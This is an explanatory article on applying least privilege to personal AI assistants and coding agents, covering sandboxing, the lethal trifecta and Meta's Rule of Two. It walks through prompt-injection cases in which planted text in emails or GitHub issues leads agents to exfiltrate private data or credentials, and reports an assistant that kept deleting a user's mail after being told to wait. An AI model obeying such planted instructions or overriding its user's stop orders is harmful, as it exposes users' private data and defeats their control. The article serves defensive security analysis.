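# Least privilege for personal AI assistants, and why they are hard to isolate

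## Least privilege and the assistants it is applied to

A personal AI assistant is a program built around a language model that does errands for one person, such as finding an invoice or moving a meeting. It works through that person's own email, files, calendar and online accounts. This access makes the assistant useful, but it also determines how much harm it can do if it makes a mistake or someone tricks it. The principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security, limits this kind of harm by requiring that a program or person have only the access needed for the job, and only for as long as the job lasts.

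### The principle and its vocabulary

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave the standard statement of least privilege: every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The rule limits damage because a program cannot misuse access it does not have, whether through a bug, an operator's mistake or an intruder's takeover. It also narrows what people must check. If a payroll file is wrong and only two of the two hundred programs on a machine can alter it, an investigator has only those two to examine.

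Applying least privilege requires distinguishing between permissions, grants, credentials and scopes, which people often conflate in everyday speech. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives usable definitions. A permission is one authorised operation on one resource, such as reading the messages in a particular mailbox. A grant is the decision that confers permissions, as when the user presses "Allow" on the screen that connects an assistant to that mailbox. A credential is what the assistant presents to use the grant, typically a token, which is a long secret string that the mail service issues. Each credential has a scope, the set of operations it permits.

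Effective authority is wider than any of these. It covers everything the agent can cause to happen, directly or through any credential or tool it can reach. For example, an assistant that can read the user's mailbox and open web pages can ask an online shop for a password-reset link, collect the link from the inbox, and order goods on the saved card, even though nobody granted it any permission at the shop. This is the authority that least privilege ought to limit, but it is hard to see because no settings page lists it.

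### How well people kept the principle before agents

Ordinary software is well suited to least privilege because a program such as a phone app usually does a fixed set of things. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that the developer of an Android app can therefore choose its permissions from a list and show them to the user at installation, and an analyst can read the code to see whether the app needs them. Yet researchers and companies that have measured permissions in working systems have found far more access than anyone used.

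The best-known figure comes from cloud computing, where companies rent servers and storage and give accounts, or "identities", to both staff and programs. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), which drew on more than 500 risk assessments, found that identities used 1% of the permissions granted to them. More than 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) found that 2% of permissions were used, based on 209 million identities in customers' clouds during 2023.

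Microsoft sells software for trimming permissions, and both reports promote it. The 1% figure also depends heavily on how many permissions each identity holds. More than half of the identities in the 2023 report were "super admins", with every permission on every resource, and the main cloud platforms offer over 40,000 permissions. Anyone who holds tens of thousands of permissions will use only a tiny fraction of them in a normal job. Some unused permissions exist for emergencies, so not all of them are mistakes. The figure does show how readily organisations grant total access.

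A study of GitHub, the code-hosting service, is better evidence because its method is open to inspection. Projects on GitHub can have workflows, scripts that run automatically, for example to test each change to the code. Every workflow receives a temporary token for the project's repository, where the code is stored. In *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022) collected 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories and classed 99.8% as over-privileged because their tokens could change the code as well as read it, whereas a workflow that runs tests only needs to read it.

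The number mostly reflects developers leaving a default unchanged. GitHub at that time issued tokens with both read and write access unless a developer added a line to restrict them, and only about 900 of the workflows contained such a line. Of those, 62% were restricted to read-only. The figure also somewhat overstates the excess, because the researchers found repositories through the traces that workflows leave when they act on GitHub, and their sample therefore leaned towards workflows that had some reason to write.

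GitHub (2023) then changed the default to read-only, but only for new customers and new repositories. Existing ones kept their settings, and new repositories in existing organisations inherited the organisation's setting. In *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, Huang and Lin followed 18,938 workflows in popular, active projects and found that the share declaring no permissions fell only from 84.7% in December 2022 to 74.9% in September 2024. Only 9.5% set permissions separately for each job, which is the practice closest to least privilege.

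GitHub also released a tool that monitors a workflow and recommends the minimum permissions it needs. Workflows are among the easiest cases for least privilege because the script does much the same thing on every run, so a developer can see which permissions it uses and remove the rest. Even so, most developers in Huang and Lin's sample had not declared any permissions. People setting up an assistant at home are unlikely to be more careful.

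### How an agent works

A personal assistant has no fixed routine to watch. It is an agent, which Parkinson and colleagues describe as a language model combined with tools, credentials and an objective. A tool is a function the model can call by name, such as "search email" or "create calendar event".

The software around the model sends it the user's request and a description of each tool. The model replies with the name of a tool and the inputs for it, for example to search for messages from last week. The software runs the search with a stored credential and adds the results to the text the model reads next. The model uses those results to choose another tool, and the loop continues until the model produces a final answer. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise them and save the summary to a text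 file. The agent searches the mail, retrieves messages and writes the file, in a sequence that no programmer specified beforehand.

Prompt injection exploits this loop. The user's request and a stranger's email both reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the text it should follow from the text it shouldn't. The agent may therefore carry out an instruction that an attacker has placed in something it reads. Christodorescu and colleagues describe such a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which has access to its user's mail. The attacker sent a message containing a hidden instruction. When the user asked for a summary, Copilot followed the instruction, gathered private data and hid it in a harmless-looking link. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker.

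Developers cannot forbid agents from following instructions in outside text, because an agent learns how to use a tool from the instructions in the tool's documentation. Developers train models to give such text less weight than the user's words, but Christodorescu and colleagues regard this training as a best-effort measure that determined attackers get around. They want least privilege as a further layer, to limit what an agent can reach when an attacker controls it.

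One common way to limit a program is to isolate it. The *Sandbox* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes a restricted environment that keeps software from using any system resources except those it is authorised to use. In practice, that often means access to few files and little or no network access. A virtual machine is a larger enclosure that simulates a computer. NIST's *Virtual Machine (VM)* entry includes a definition that covers virtual hardware, an operating system and applications. A program that wrecks its virtual machine should leave the real computer unharmed.

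These walls protect the machine but do much less to protect the user's accounts elsewhere. If a sandboxed agent holds a token for the user's mailbox and can contact the mail service, it can delete the mail just as well as an agent outside the sandbox. Saltzer and Schroeder used a separate word, confinement, for giving a borrowed program access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. Confinement is closer to what the user of an assistant wants, but it is harder to provide.

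### Why one program for every task strains the principle

Least privilege depends on someone being able to specify the job, as a developer can for a phone app. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that with an agent there is no app or developer in the relevant sense, only a model that can perform almost any function and a user, who may know nothing about security, typing a request. The right permissions depend on that request, so they can't be known until the user makes it.

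One example is an agent that operates a web browser. A user asks it to open issue 745, an entry in a software project's list of problems, and comment that the work is finished. The agent needs access only to that issue and its comment box, not to the rest of the site or the rest of the browser, where the user may be signed in to a dozen services. Next the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent no longer needs to write, so its permissions should change. The software could clear everything the agent has read and work out new permissions, which is safe but discards context the agent may need. Or it could keep the context while it sets the new permissions, but then a stranger's text in that context might influence the choice.

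Most deployments avoid the problem by giving an agent the same access to all its tools whatever the current task, according to Christodorescu and colleagues. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub with an older, broad type of token. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes two read-only tools, but the assistant has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them on every repository its user can access. A token limited to reading that one repository would be enough for the summary, but not for the user's next request, to repair a failing build, which requires changing code.

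General-purpose programs are much older than agents. A web browser, for example, runs code from strangers all day, and people still use it for banking. Christodorescu and colleagues compare browsers with agents. A browser tracks which site each script came from and applies rules based on that origin, so a script from one site ordinarily can't read another site's pages. An agent has no comparably reliable record of where an instruction came from. A website's owner also chooses which scripts to include, while people expect an agent to pick up new instructions as it works, because their own requests leave so much out.

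The argument is convincing against any single fixed set of permissions, because a set broad enough for every errand will be too broad for nearly all of them. But it does not rule out software that works out suitable permissions for one errand at a time, and Christodorescu and colleagues list doing this as a research problem they hope to see solved.

Access also tends to grow once an agent is in use. In July 2026 Microsoft described on its security blog a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a read-only role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, adds broader write access than intended, and rarely revisits the decision. Microsoft also warned against judging connections one at a time. Access to email and access to files may each look low-risk, but an agent with both can correlate the data and take actions that no one authorised as a whole.

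### A cancelled flight

For example, an airline cancels a flight, and the user asks a personal assistant to rebook it. The assistant reads the airline's email, checks the calendar for a time that works, pays the fare difference, and writes to a colleague who was going to meet the user at the airport. The inbox also contains a stranger's email with a planted instruction for any assistant that reads it to forward the user's private messages to an outside address.

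The table compares the access this errand needs with the access an assistant has when its user has connected whole accounts and left every tool available.

| Step | Access the task needs | Access a typical connected assistant holds |
|---|---|---|
| Read the cancellation | Read the airline's messages about this booking | Read every message in the mailbox, including old ones and password-reset links |
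| Check the calendar | See free and busy times around the travel date | Read every event with its guests and notes; create, change and delete events |
| Rebook and pay | Change this booking; make one payment to this airline, up to an agreed amount | Use a signed-in browser and a saved card, at any shop |
| Tell the colleague | Send one message to one address | Send any message, with attachments, to anyone |
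| Anything else | Nothing | Read and edit stored files, contacts and other connected accounts |
| Duration | Until the rebooking is complete | Until the user disconnects the accounts |

With the broad access, the attack depends very little on luck. The stranger puts the airline's name in the subject line, so the assistant's search for the cancellation returns both the genuine notice and the stranger's email, and the model reads the planted instruction. If it complies, it can collect the private messages and send them out. The accounts' settings don't prevent this, because the user allowed the assistant to read and send mail.

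With narrow access, the attack fails at several points. The assistant would not open the stranger's email. If it did, it could not read the private messages, and it could write only to the colleague. Even narrow access combines private data, outside text and a way to send messages, but the worst result would be a strange note to the colleague, a bad booking or an overpayment up to the agreed limit.

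The narrow column is hard to write before the assistant starts, because some of the facts needed to set the permissions are in the accounts that the permissions are supposed to protect. The user said "rebook my flight" and named no airline, email address or price. The assistant finds the airline by searching the inbox, where it reads at least the senders and subjects of unrelated messages. It may have to check the calendar to learn which colleague to write to.

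## How personal assistants differ from coding agents

A coding agent, which reads, writes and runs code, is usually easier to write permissions for than the assistant that rebooked the flight. Its user asks for a change to one project, so the project defines most of what the agent needs. The two kinds of agent work alike underneath, and *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) finds that coding agents have the same potential for unintended actions as general-purpose ones. But their different purposes affect how tightly each can be confined.

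### What the agent needs, and who wrote it

Coding tasks vary a great deal, but the agent repeats the same operations. It searches files, edits them, runs the program and reads the error. A personal assistant's operations vary more from task to task. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended in a recent email. The assistant needs access to the inbox and a booking tool. If Bob's email links to a shared document with the details, the assistant also needs access to the user's file storage, which permissions fixed at the start would not have included.

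Geambasu and colleagues suspect that requests to personal assistants repeat more than they seem to. Many people, for example, will want to book what a friend recommended or move money into savings. They propose having AI systems build and test one program for each common errand and share it among users. If that works, an assistant's tasks will become more predictable. For now, personal agents commonly improvise a plan within seconds of each request.

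Personal assistants and coding agents also need different data. A coding agent needs source code and documentation, which may be valuable but rarely give access to anything else unless someone has left passwords in the folder. A personal assistant with access to a mailbox can read private correspondence and use password-reset links to get into the user's other accounts.

Personal assistants also read much more text written by strangers than coding agents do. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim et al. (2026) examined three open-source coding agents and three web agents, which operate a browser for their user. The coding agents mostly work in folders that their users trust, but the web agents constantly read pages by unknown authors, often while signed in to the user's accounts. The coding agents are restricted in what they may do and ask the user before sensitive operations,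 while the web agents filter incoming pages and try to keep passwords from the model. None of the three web agents asked the user to approve a purchase.

Six agents are a small sample, and results from browsers may not apply to email. But a mailbox has the same weakness, since anyone who knows the address can add text to it. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) treats contacts and drafts in an email program as trusted, and messages and attachments as untrusted because outsiders write them. Kim et al. warn that a project folder can also contain hidden instructions, in code and documentation that look trustworthy.

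### Where the effects land and whether anyone can undo them

When a coding agent edits a file, the change is saved to a disk that the user controls. The results of a personal assistant's actions are often held by someone else, such as a colleague who receives a message or an airline that changes a booking.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes:

- no effect;
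- restorable;
- compensable, where a further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known cost;
- hard to recover;
- irreversible.

An earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone recorded it in full, the user can put it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. An edit to a private copy of some code usually meets all three conditions. A sent email fails the last one, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards.

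*CoAgent* (2026) lists external mail and payments among the few operations that cannot be reversed at all. This is slightly too strong for payments, because a shop may give a refund. However, the shop decides whether to give one, and a refund does not help if the flight the user wanted has since sold out.

Undo for code can also fail. Waghmare and Sufi tested it on Git, the system most programmers use to record versions of a project. Git saves each set of changes as a commit, which it can later reverse. When the agent committed halfway through merging two lines of work, the documented undo restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way. When a colleague had made a later commit, the undo removed the colleague's commit from the branch instead of the agent's. The colleague's file was still on the disk, though, and a programmer could repair the damage without asking anybody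 outside the project, which isn't possible when an assistant has disclosed information.

Irreversible actions look rare in the available usage data. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, as classified by Anthropic's own model, Claude. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and counting by call gives extra weight to long runs of file edits. The share of calls is also a poor measure of how often an errand includes an irreversible action. If an assistant makes thirty harmless searches and then one payment, only about 3% of its calls are irreversible, but the user still can't undo the payment.

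### Who can check the work

In the same study, Anthropic says that software is unusually easy to check because people can run it. Developers can test an agent's code, compare versions and review the result before release, whereas checking work in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort.

A personal assistant's task rarely comes with a test. Geambasu and colleagues show a short script that a model wrote for the Airbnb request. It searches the mail for "from:Bob airbnb", extracts a listing and dates, and books them. If the user knows two Bobs, the script can book the wrong house and return a confirmation without raising an error.

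Personal assistants differ from coding agents more in how much they retain between tasks than in how long they run. In early 2026 the median turn in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes, and other systems already worked for hours. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) describes personal agents as keeping memories, settings and records of past tool use across sessions, and some load these files back into the text the model reads. A sentence that an attacker plants in the memory could therefore influence a task weeks later. Coding agents also keep saved instructions, but a developer can delete the working copy and start again from a known version. A user who wiped an assistant's memory would lose the preferences that made it useful.

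The user's expertise also matters, and Anthropic has designed two products around it. *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Claude Code at first let the agent read files freely but asked the user to approve file changes, shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and network access. Anthropic thought this workable because the average user was a developer who could read such commands and knew which ones delete things. Claude Cowork does general office work, and Anthropic did not expect its users to judge, for example, a one-line command that finds and deletes every temporary file in a folder. It therefore put Cowork inside a virtual machine that could access only the folder the user had chosen. Anthropic argues that the boundary should be absolute if approving an exception takes expertise that the typical user lacks.

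The argument is sound about shell commands but depends on an assumption about who uses which product. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, and many of the users it could classify worked in business, design, management or science. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success, which required evidence such as passing tests or committed work, 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Such evidence doesn't show that a lawyer who got a working script would have recognised a dangerous command.

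Technical staff can also miss a malicious instruction. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. The prompt included an instruction, among ordinary setup steps, to send cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Frequent approval requests also wear down anyone's attention.

For some errands, the assistant's user is the better judge. A person who can't read a shell command can still tell whether a message to their sister is right, provided the screen shows the recipient and the whole text. The same person couldn't judge a request to run a script that sends the message. The way the software presents an action therefore matters as much as the user's training, although even a clear screen won't help much in spotting an address that differs from the real one by a letter.

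The table sets out the usual pattern.

| Dimension | Coding agent on one project | Personal assistant with connected accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Varied changes, but to a known project | The errand reveals what it needs as it goes |
| Data needed | Code and documentation | Mail, calendar, files, payment details |
| Authors of what it reads | Mostly the project's own team, plus outside libraries | Anyone who can send the user a message |
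| Where effects land | Files the user controls | Other people and companies |
| Undo | Usually possible, with some traps | Often impossible after sending or paying |
| Testing | Run the code | Seldom any test except the outcome |
| Duration | Seconds to hours; easy to start afresh | Short errands, with memory that persists |
| User's judgement | Often able to read commands | Able to judge a plain message, seldom a command |

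### Working on a copy of the project

Several of these traits together let a developer give a coding agent a copy of the project. Git can clone the project and its history into a second folder, where everything still works. The agent edits the clone and runs the tests there, then submits its changes as a pull request, a proposal that shows every altered line. The original project doesn't change until someone merges the request.

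A coding agent can do most of its work with little or no network access. It has to reach the company that runs the model, and it may need to download libraries, but a short list of permitted sites covers both. According to Kim et al., OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs shell commands by default in a sandbox with no network access and needs the user's approval to run one outside it.

In August 2026, the programmer Micah Lee documented a complete setup of this kind in *Sandboxing coding agents*. He creates a GitHub token that works on only one repository. It can read and write code, issues and pull requests, but can only read the results of automated runs. The agent works in a Docker sandbox, a small virtual machine, and Lee stores the token for that sandbox alone. Docker's instructions suggest saving one GitHub login for all sandboxes to share, but Lee advises against this because each agent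 would then have access to his whole account.

The agent also signs its commits with its own cryptographic key, so that readers can tell them from Lee's. He registered the key with GitHub for signing only. If he had also registered it for logging in, the agent could have opened every repository that he can. He makes a separate clone for each agent, so that two can work at once without overwriting each other's files. In his trial, the agent added a note to a file, signed the commit and opened a pull request in 30 seconds without asking for permission. Lee then reviewed the change and merged it.

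Unless the repository blocks direct changes to the main version, the arrangement relies on the agent to follow instructions and submit its work for review, because its token can write to the repository's code. GitHub enforces the review for its own Copilot cloud agent, which can push changes to only one branch (a separate line of work) and can't approve or merge its own pull requests. By default, GitHub also puts the agent behind a firewall, with a list of sites from which it may download libraries. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* explains that the agent can't reach any other repository.

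Giving a coding agent a copy of a project protects the original from damage but doesn't stop the agent from reading secrets. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a mode in which the agent works on a private clone and can't write to the original folder. It can still read everything in that folder, including password files that Git leaves out of the project's history. If the agent works directly in the developer's folder instead, it can change files that run automatically at the next commit. These files don't appear in Git's list of changes, so a reviewer could miss them. Docker advises treating the agent's changes like a pull request from an untrusted contributor.

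### Why there is no spare mailbox

A user could export a mailbox and let an assistant search or summarise the copy with little risk, as long as the assistant had no way to send anything out. But the copy goes out of date when the next message arrives, and the assistant can't send email from it. To do that, it needs access to the real mail service, where its emails arrive within seconds with no merge step in between. A copy is even less useful for a bank account, because it can't be used to pay a bill.

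A practice mailbox is also a weak test of an assistant, because it can't expose faults that occur only in a larger one. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, had an assistant called OpenClaw working well on what she called her "toy inbox". She then pointed it at her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had already removed all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in its settings. In her account, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces a long conversation with a shorter version, and her instruction to wait was lost. The assistant kept deleting while she sent repeated messages telling it to stop.

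A draft is the closest thing a mailbox has to a pull request. *Task-State Governance* (2026) classifies clearing a draft field as reversible and completing a financial settlement as irreversible. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) builds the same distinction into the software that runs an agent. The software holds reversible changes in a buffer it can discard, and uses a separate procedure for sending an email. If an assistant can only write drafts, its user can review each message before sending it, as a developer reviews a change before merging it. But the user can't take back a sent email the way a developer can revert a merged change. Reviewing every message also takes the user's attention.

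There is little research on repairing such effects afterwards. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 27 offered any form of rollback.

### Cases that don't fit the labels

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that programming work can expose a person as badly as email can. The demonstration used GitHub's official connector, which lets an agent use a person's GitHub account through MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools. The researchers set up a demonstration account with several private repositories and a public one containing a Pac-Man game. Anyone on GitHub can post an issue on a public repository, so they posted one complaining that the author deserved more recognition. They asked for a section about the author, drawn from all of the author's repositories, and a list of those repositories.

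The user then asked the agent to look at the game's open issues. The agent read the planted issue, went through the private repositories and opened a pull request on the public repository. There, anyone could read the names of the user's private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. The program asked for confirmation of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" instead.

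In the demonstration, the agent leaked private data by opening a pull request, the same step that serves as a safeguard in Lee's setup. The agent held a credential for the whole account while it read a stranger's text. Willison points out in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that a single connector supplied private data, malicious instructions and a way to send data out. Parkinson and colleagues observe that a token that could read only the one repository would have stopped the attack. Lee's agent could also open a public pull request, but its token reaches no other repository, so it has far less to leak.

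GitHub (2025) addressed the other half of the problem, the text the agent reads, by adding a "Lockdown mode" to the connector in December 2025. According to GitHub's documentation, when this mode is on, an agent working in a public repository sees issues and comments only from people who have permission to change the code. The agent therefore no longer sees bug reports from outsiders, which its user may have wanted summarised.

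This agent is hard to classify because the researchers used Claude Desktop, a general chat program, for a programming task. A dedicated coding agent can be just as exposed. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* warns that a coding agent run on a personal laptop with no sandbox has the same access as its user and can find and use stored logins.

An assistant that only drafts calendar entries is easier to confine than Lee's coding agent. Suppose it reads the user's typed request and the free and busy times, then writes a proposed entry that appears in the calendar only after the user accepts it. It reads nothing that a stranger wrote, and the user can judge the draft without training and discard it. Small changes would remove this advantage. If the assistant could read event descriptions, it would take in text from anyone who sends an invitation, and if it could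 add guests to a live entry, the calendar service might email them at once.

The difference lies in the authority an agent holds and the content it reads. The product label tends to match these because coding agents usually start in one project and assistants usually start with connected accounts, but either can expand beyond that. Between October 2025 and April 2026, data analysis and document writing grew from about 10% to 20% of Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's sample. Deploying and running software, which can mean changing a live service rather than a copy, grew from 14% to 21%.

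## Why isolation costs a personal assistant its usefulness

An assistant that reads only its user's typed request and drafts calendar entries is easy to confine, but most people also want an assistant to read their mail and deal with what it finds. Two well-known rules of thumb describe when this becomes dangerous, and the main remedy in both is to take some ability away from the agent. However, the user of a personal assistant wants every ability that a developer could remove.

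### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal a user's data:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally "in a way that could be used to steal your data".

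An injected instruction makes the model gather the private data and send it out through the external channel. The theft fails if any of the three capabilities is missing.

Willison counts many things as external channels. An agent that can request a web page can put stolen text into the address, and the website's owner will then find it in the site's logs. Loading an image can leak data the same way, as can a link the user clicks. He lists attacks on more than a dozen products since 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's NotebookLM. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel. But when users combine tools from different makers, no single vendor can do that.

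Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and on a similarly named rule for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises that an agent should have at most two of three abilities within a session: to process untrustworthy inputs, to access sensitive systems or private data, and to "change state or communicate externally". If an agent needs all three in one session, a person has to approve its actions or the developer has to provide another reliable check.

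The two rules differ in their third condition. Willison's covers only communication that could carry data to an attacker. Meta's covers all external communication and any change of state, such as deleting a file, moving a meeting or paying a bill, even if no information leaks. An assistant that can read and delete mail but cannot send anything falls outside Willison's trifecta, because deleting a message sends the attacker no data. It has all three properties under Meta's rule, and with good reason, since a stranger's email could make it delete an airline's cancellation notice. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the wider condition because his own covered only data theft, and prompt injection can do other harm.

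### Applying the rules to a mailbox

A mailbox by itself meets every condition of both rules. The software developer Martin Fowler (2026) observes in *Agentic Email* that direct access to an email account brings the whole trifecta. The account holds private correspondence, receives text from anyone who knows the address, and sends messages. Willison imagines an attacker trying to get into the user's other accounts. The attacker emails the assistant, saying that its user wants password-reset messages forwarded to a new address and then deleted from the inbox. Deleting them would hide the theft.

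Meta describes a similar attack on an imaginary Email-Bot, which summarises new mail, searches old mail and sends replies. It gives three ways to stop the attack, each removing one property. The last column of the table below applies them to the cancelled flight.

| Property removed | Meta's design for Email-Bot | Effect on rebooking the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted inputs | Reads mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends | Misses the airline's notice unless the user has listed the airline |
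| Sensitive systems and private data | Works where there is nothing sensitive, such as a test environment | Can look up flights, but not the booking or the calendar |
| Unsupervised contact and changes | Sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Prepares everything, then waits for approval of the booking, the payment and the message |

Restricting whose messages an assistant reads protects less than it seems to, because a friend can forward a stranger's text and an attacker can take over a friend's account. It also excludes much of the mail people want help with, such as messages from unfamiliar companies and people. Without access to private data, an email assistant has almost nothing to do. Most designs for personal assistants instead limit sending and acting, because the assistant can still read messages and prepare responses.

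Meta's example of a travel assistant takes this approach. The assistant searches the web and holds the user's private details, so a person must confirm every reservation and payment. The assistant may also open only web addresses from trusted sources, not ones it composed itself. Otherwise, it could leak the user's details in a web address while searching, before there was anything to confirm.

### Gaps in the Rule of Two

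Meta's diagram of the rule originally labelled each pair of properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm even without access to private data or systems. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

Meta's definitions contain an answer, because the second property covers sensitive systems as well as private data. An agent without that property can change only things that matter little, such as files in a sandbox. Meta has also changed the label in the diagram to "lower risk". The rule holds under this definition, but developers have to decide which systems are sensitive, and that isn't always obvious beforehand. For example, a calendar used mostly for lunches may not seem sensitive, but a stranger's email could make the assistant cancel a hospital appointment.

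The rule is also unclear about whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state, a question raised in mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary posted on a security weblog. This matters for assistants that keep a memory between sessions. If saving a note counts as a change of state, an assistant that reads mail and remembers anything has all three properties, and the rule would require supervision for nearly everything it does. If saving a note doesn't count, the rule allows a session that can't send anything to save an attacker's note for a later session that can.

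The rule also doesn't consider how much private data a session can access. A session with one airline email and a session with ten years of correspondence are treated the same, although an attacker could steal far more from the second. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege but doesn't replace it, and lists excessive privileges and the agent's own mistakes among the problems the rule doesn't address. For example, Summer Yue's assistant deleted her mail against her instructions without any attacker being involved.

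Meta admits that some popular uses will be hard to fit into the rule, such as background processes, where asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective. Much of what people want from a personal assistant is work of this kind. For example, someone who asks for their inbox to be sorted and answered overnight does not want to be woken to approve each reply.

### The argument and its premises

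Both rules support a general argument about isolating personal assistants:

1. The assistant's value depends on its user's private data.
2. That data arrives mixed with untrusted content.
3. The user's errands end in outside contact or a change of state.
4. Isolation protects the user by removing the private data, the untrusted content or the ability to act.

Isolation therefore removes part of what the assistant is for. But the argument doesn't establish how large that part is, and a user might happily give up a small one. Each premise is also open to an objection that, if correct, would make the loss smaller.

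### How much private data an errand needs

Many errands need very little private data. Rebooking the flight requires only one airline's messages and a few days of the calendar. Other errands need none. Meta's hypothetical research assistant, for example, browses the web in a sandbox with no saved logins and has little private information beyond the user's request. If most errands are like these, people connect whole mailboxes mainly for convenience, and an assistant that received only small extracts would be nearly as useful.

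At the South by Southwest conference in March 2025, Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, criticised how much access agents have. She described an agent that finds a concert, books tickets, adds the date to the calendar and messages the user's friends. It would need access to the user's browser, payment card, calendar and messaging app, which she compared to root permission, an administrator's unrestricted control of a computer. She also expected the agent to send the data unencrypted to a company's servers for processing.

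Whittaker's agent would not need all of this access at once. It could have the card only while paying and the messaging app only while writing to friends. The strongest argument for setting permissions for each errand, or even each step, is that an attacker who takes over a session containing one booking can steal only that booking.

But small extracts don't remove the first premise, because an extract from a mailbox is still private. Someone also has to choose the extract. If the user does, they have to search the mailbox themselves, which is part of the work they wanted to hand over. If the assistant does, it has to search the whole mailbox first, as it did to find the airline. And because errands vary, an assistant that sees a different extract each day may see most of the account within a year.

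Smaller extracts also reduce how much data the assistant's provider receives, which was a large part of Whittaker's complaint. Neither the trifecta nor the Rule of Two covers that risk, because both deal with attackers who plant instructions.

### Whether models still follow planted instructions

Mixing private data with strangers' text would matter much less if models ignored instructions in that text, and recent models usually ignore them. Testers measure this by hiding an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and recording whether the agent carries it out. Many tests allow repeated attempts and count the attack as a success if any attempt works. In an adaptive test, the attacker also revises the attack after seeing it fail.

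In May 2026 Anthropic reported how Claude Opus 4.7 did on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, a set of attack tests from the security company Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The earlier Opus 4.5 did much worse on a Gray Swan benchmark. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on it succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt and 63% of the time after 100 attempts. The Decoder gives rates as high as 92% for competing models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

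Anthropic then retired the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because too few attacks on its models succeeded for the test to be informative. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, Anthropic developed the replacement with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI institutes. It has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, which cover coding, tool use and operating graphical interfaces. Attacks against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% after 15. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described the model as the company's most robust yet on the external test of indirect injection.

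| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent Red Teaming | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100, adaptive |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

The rates in the last two rows can't be compared directly with those for Opus 4.7, because the attacks are different.

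The objection looks even stronger for some uses. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios where it operated a browser in Anthropic's own software. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, as saying that attack success falls to "~0" when the company adds injection detectors and Claude Code's automatic checks on the agent's actions.

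Even if a single attempt is unlikely to succeed, the risk over many attempts can be substantial. For example, if each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*, or 9.5% for 100 attempts and 63% for 1,000.

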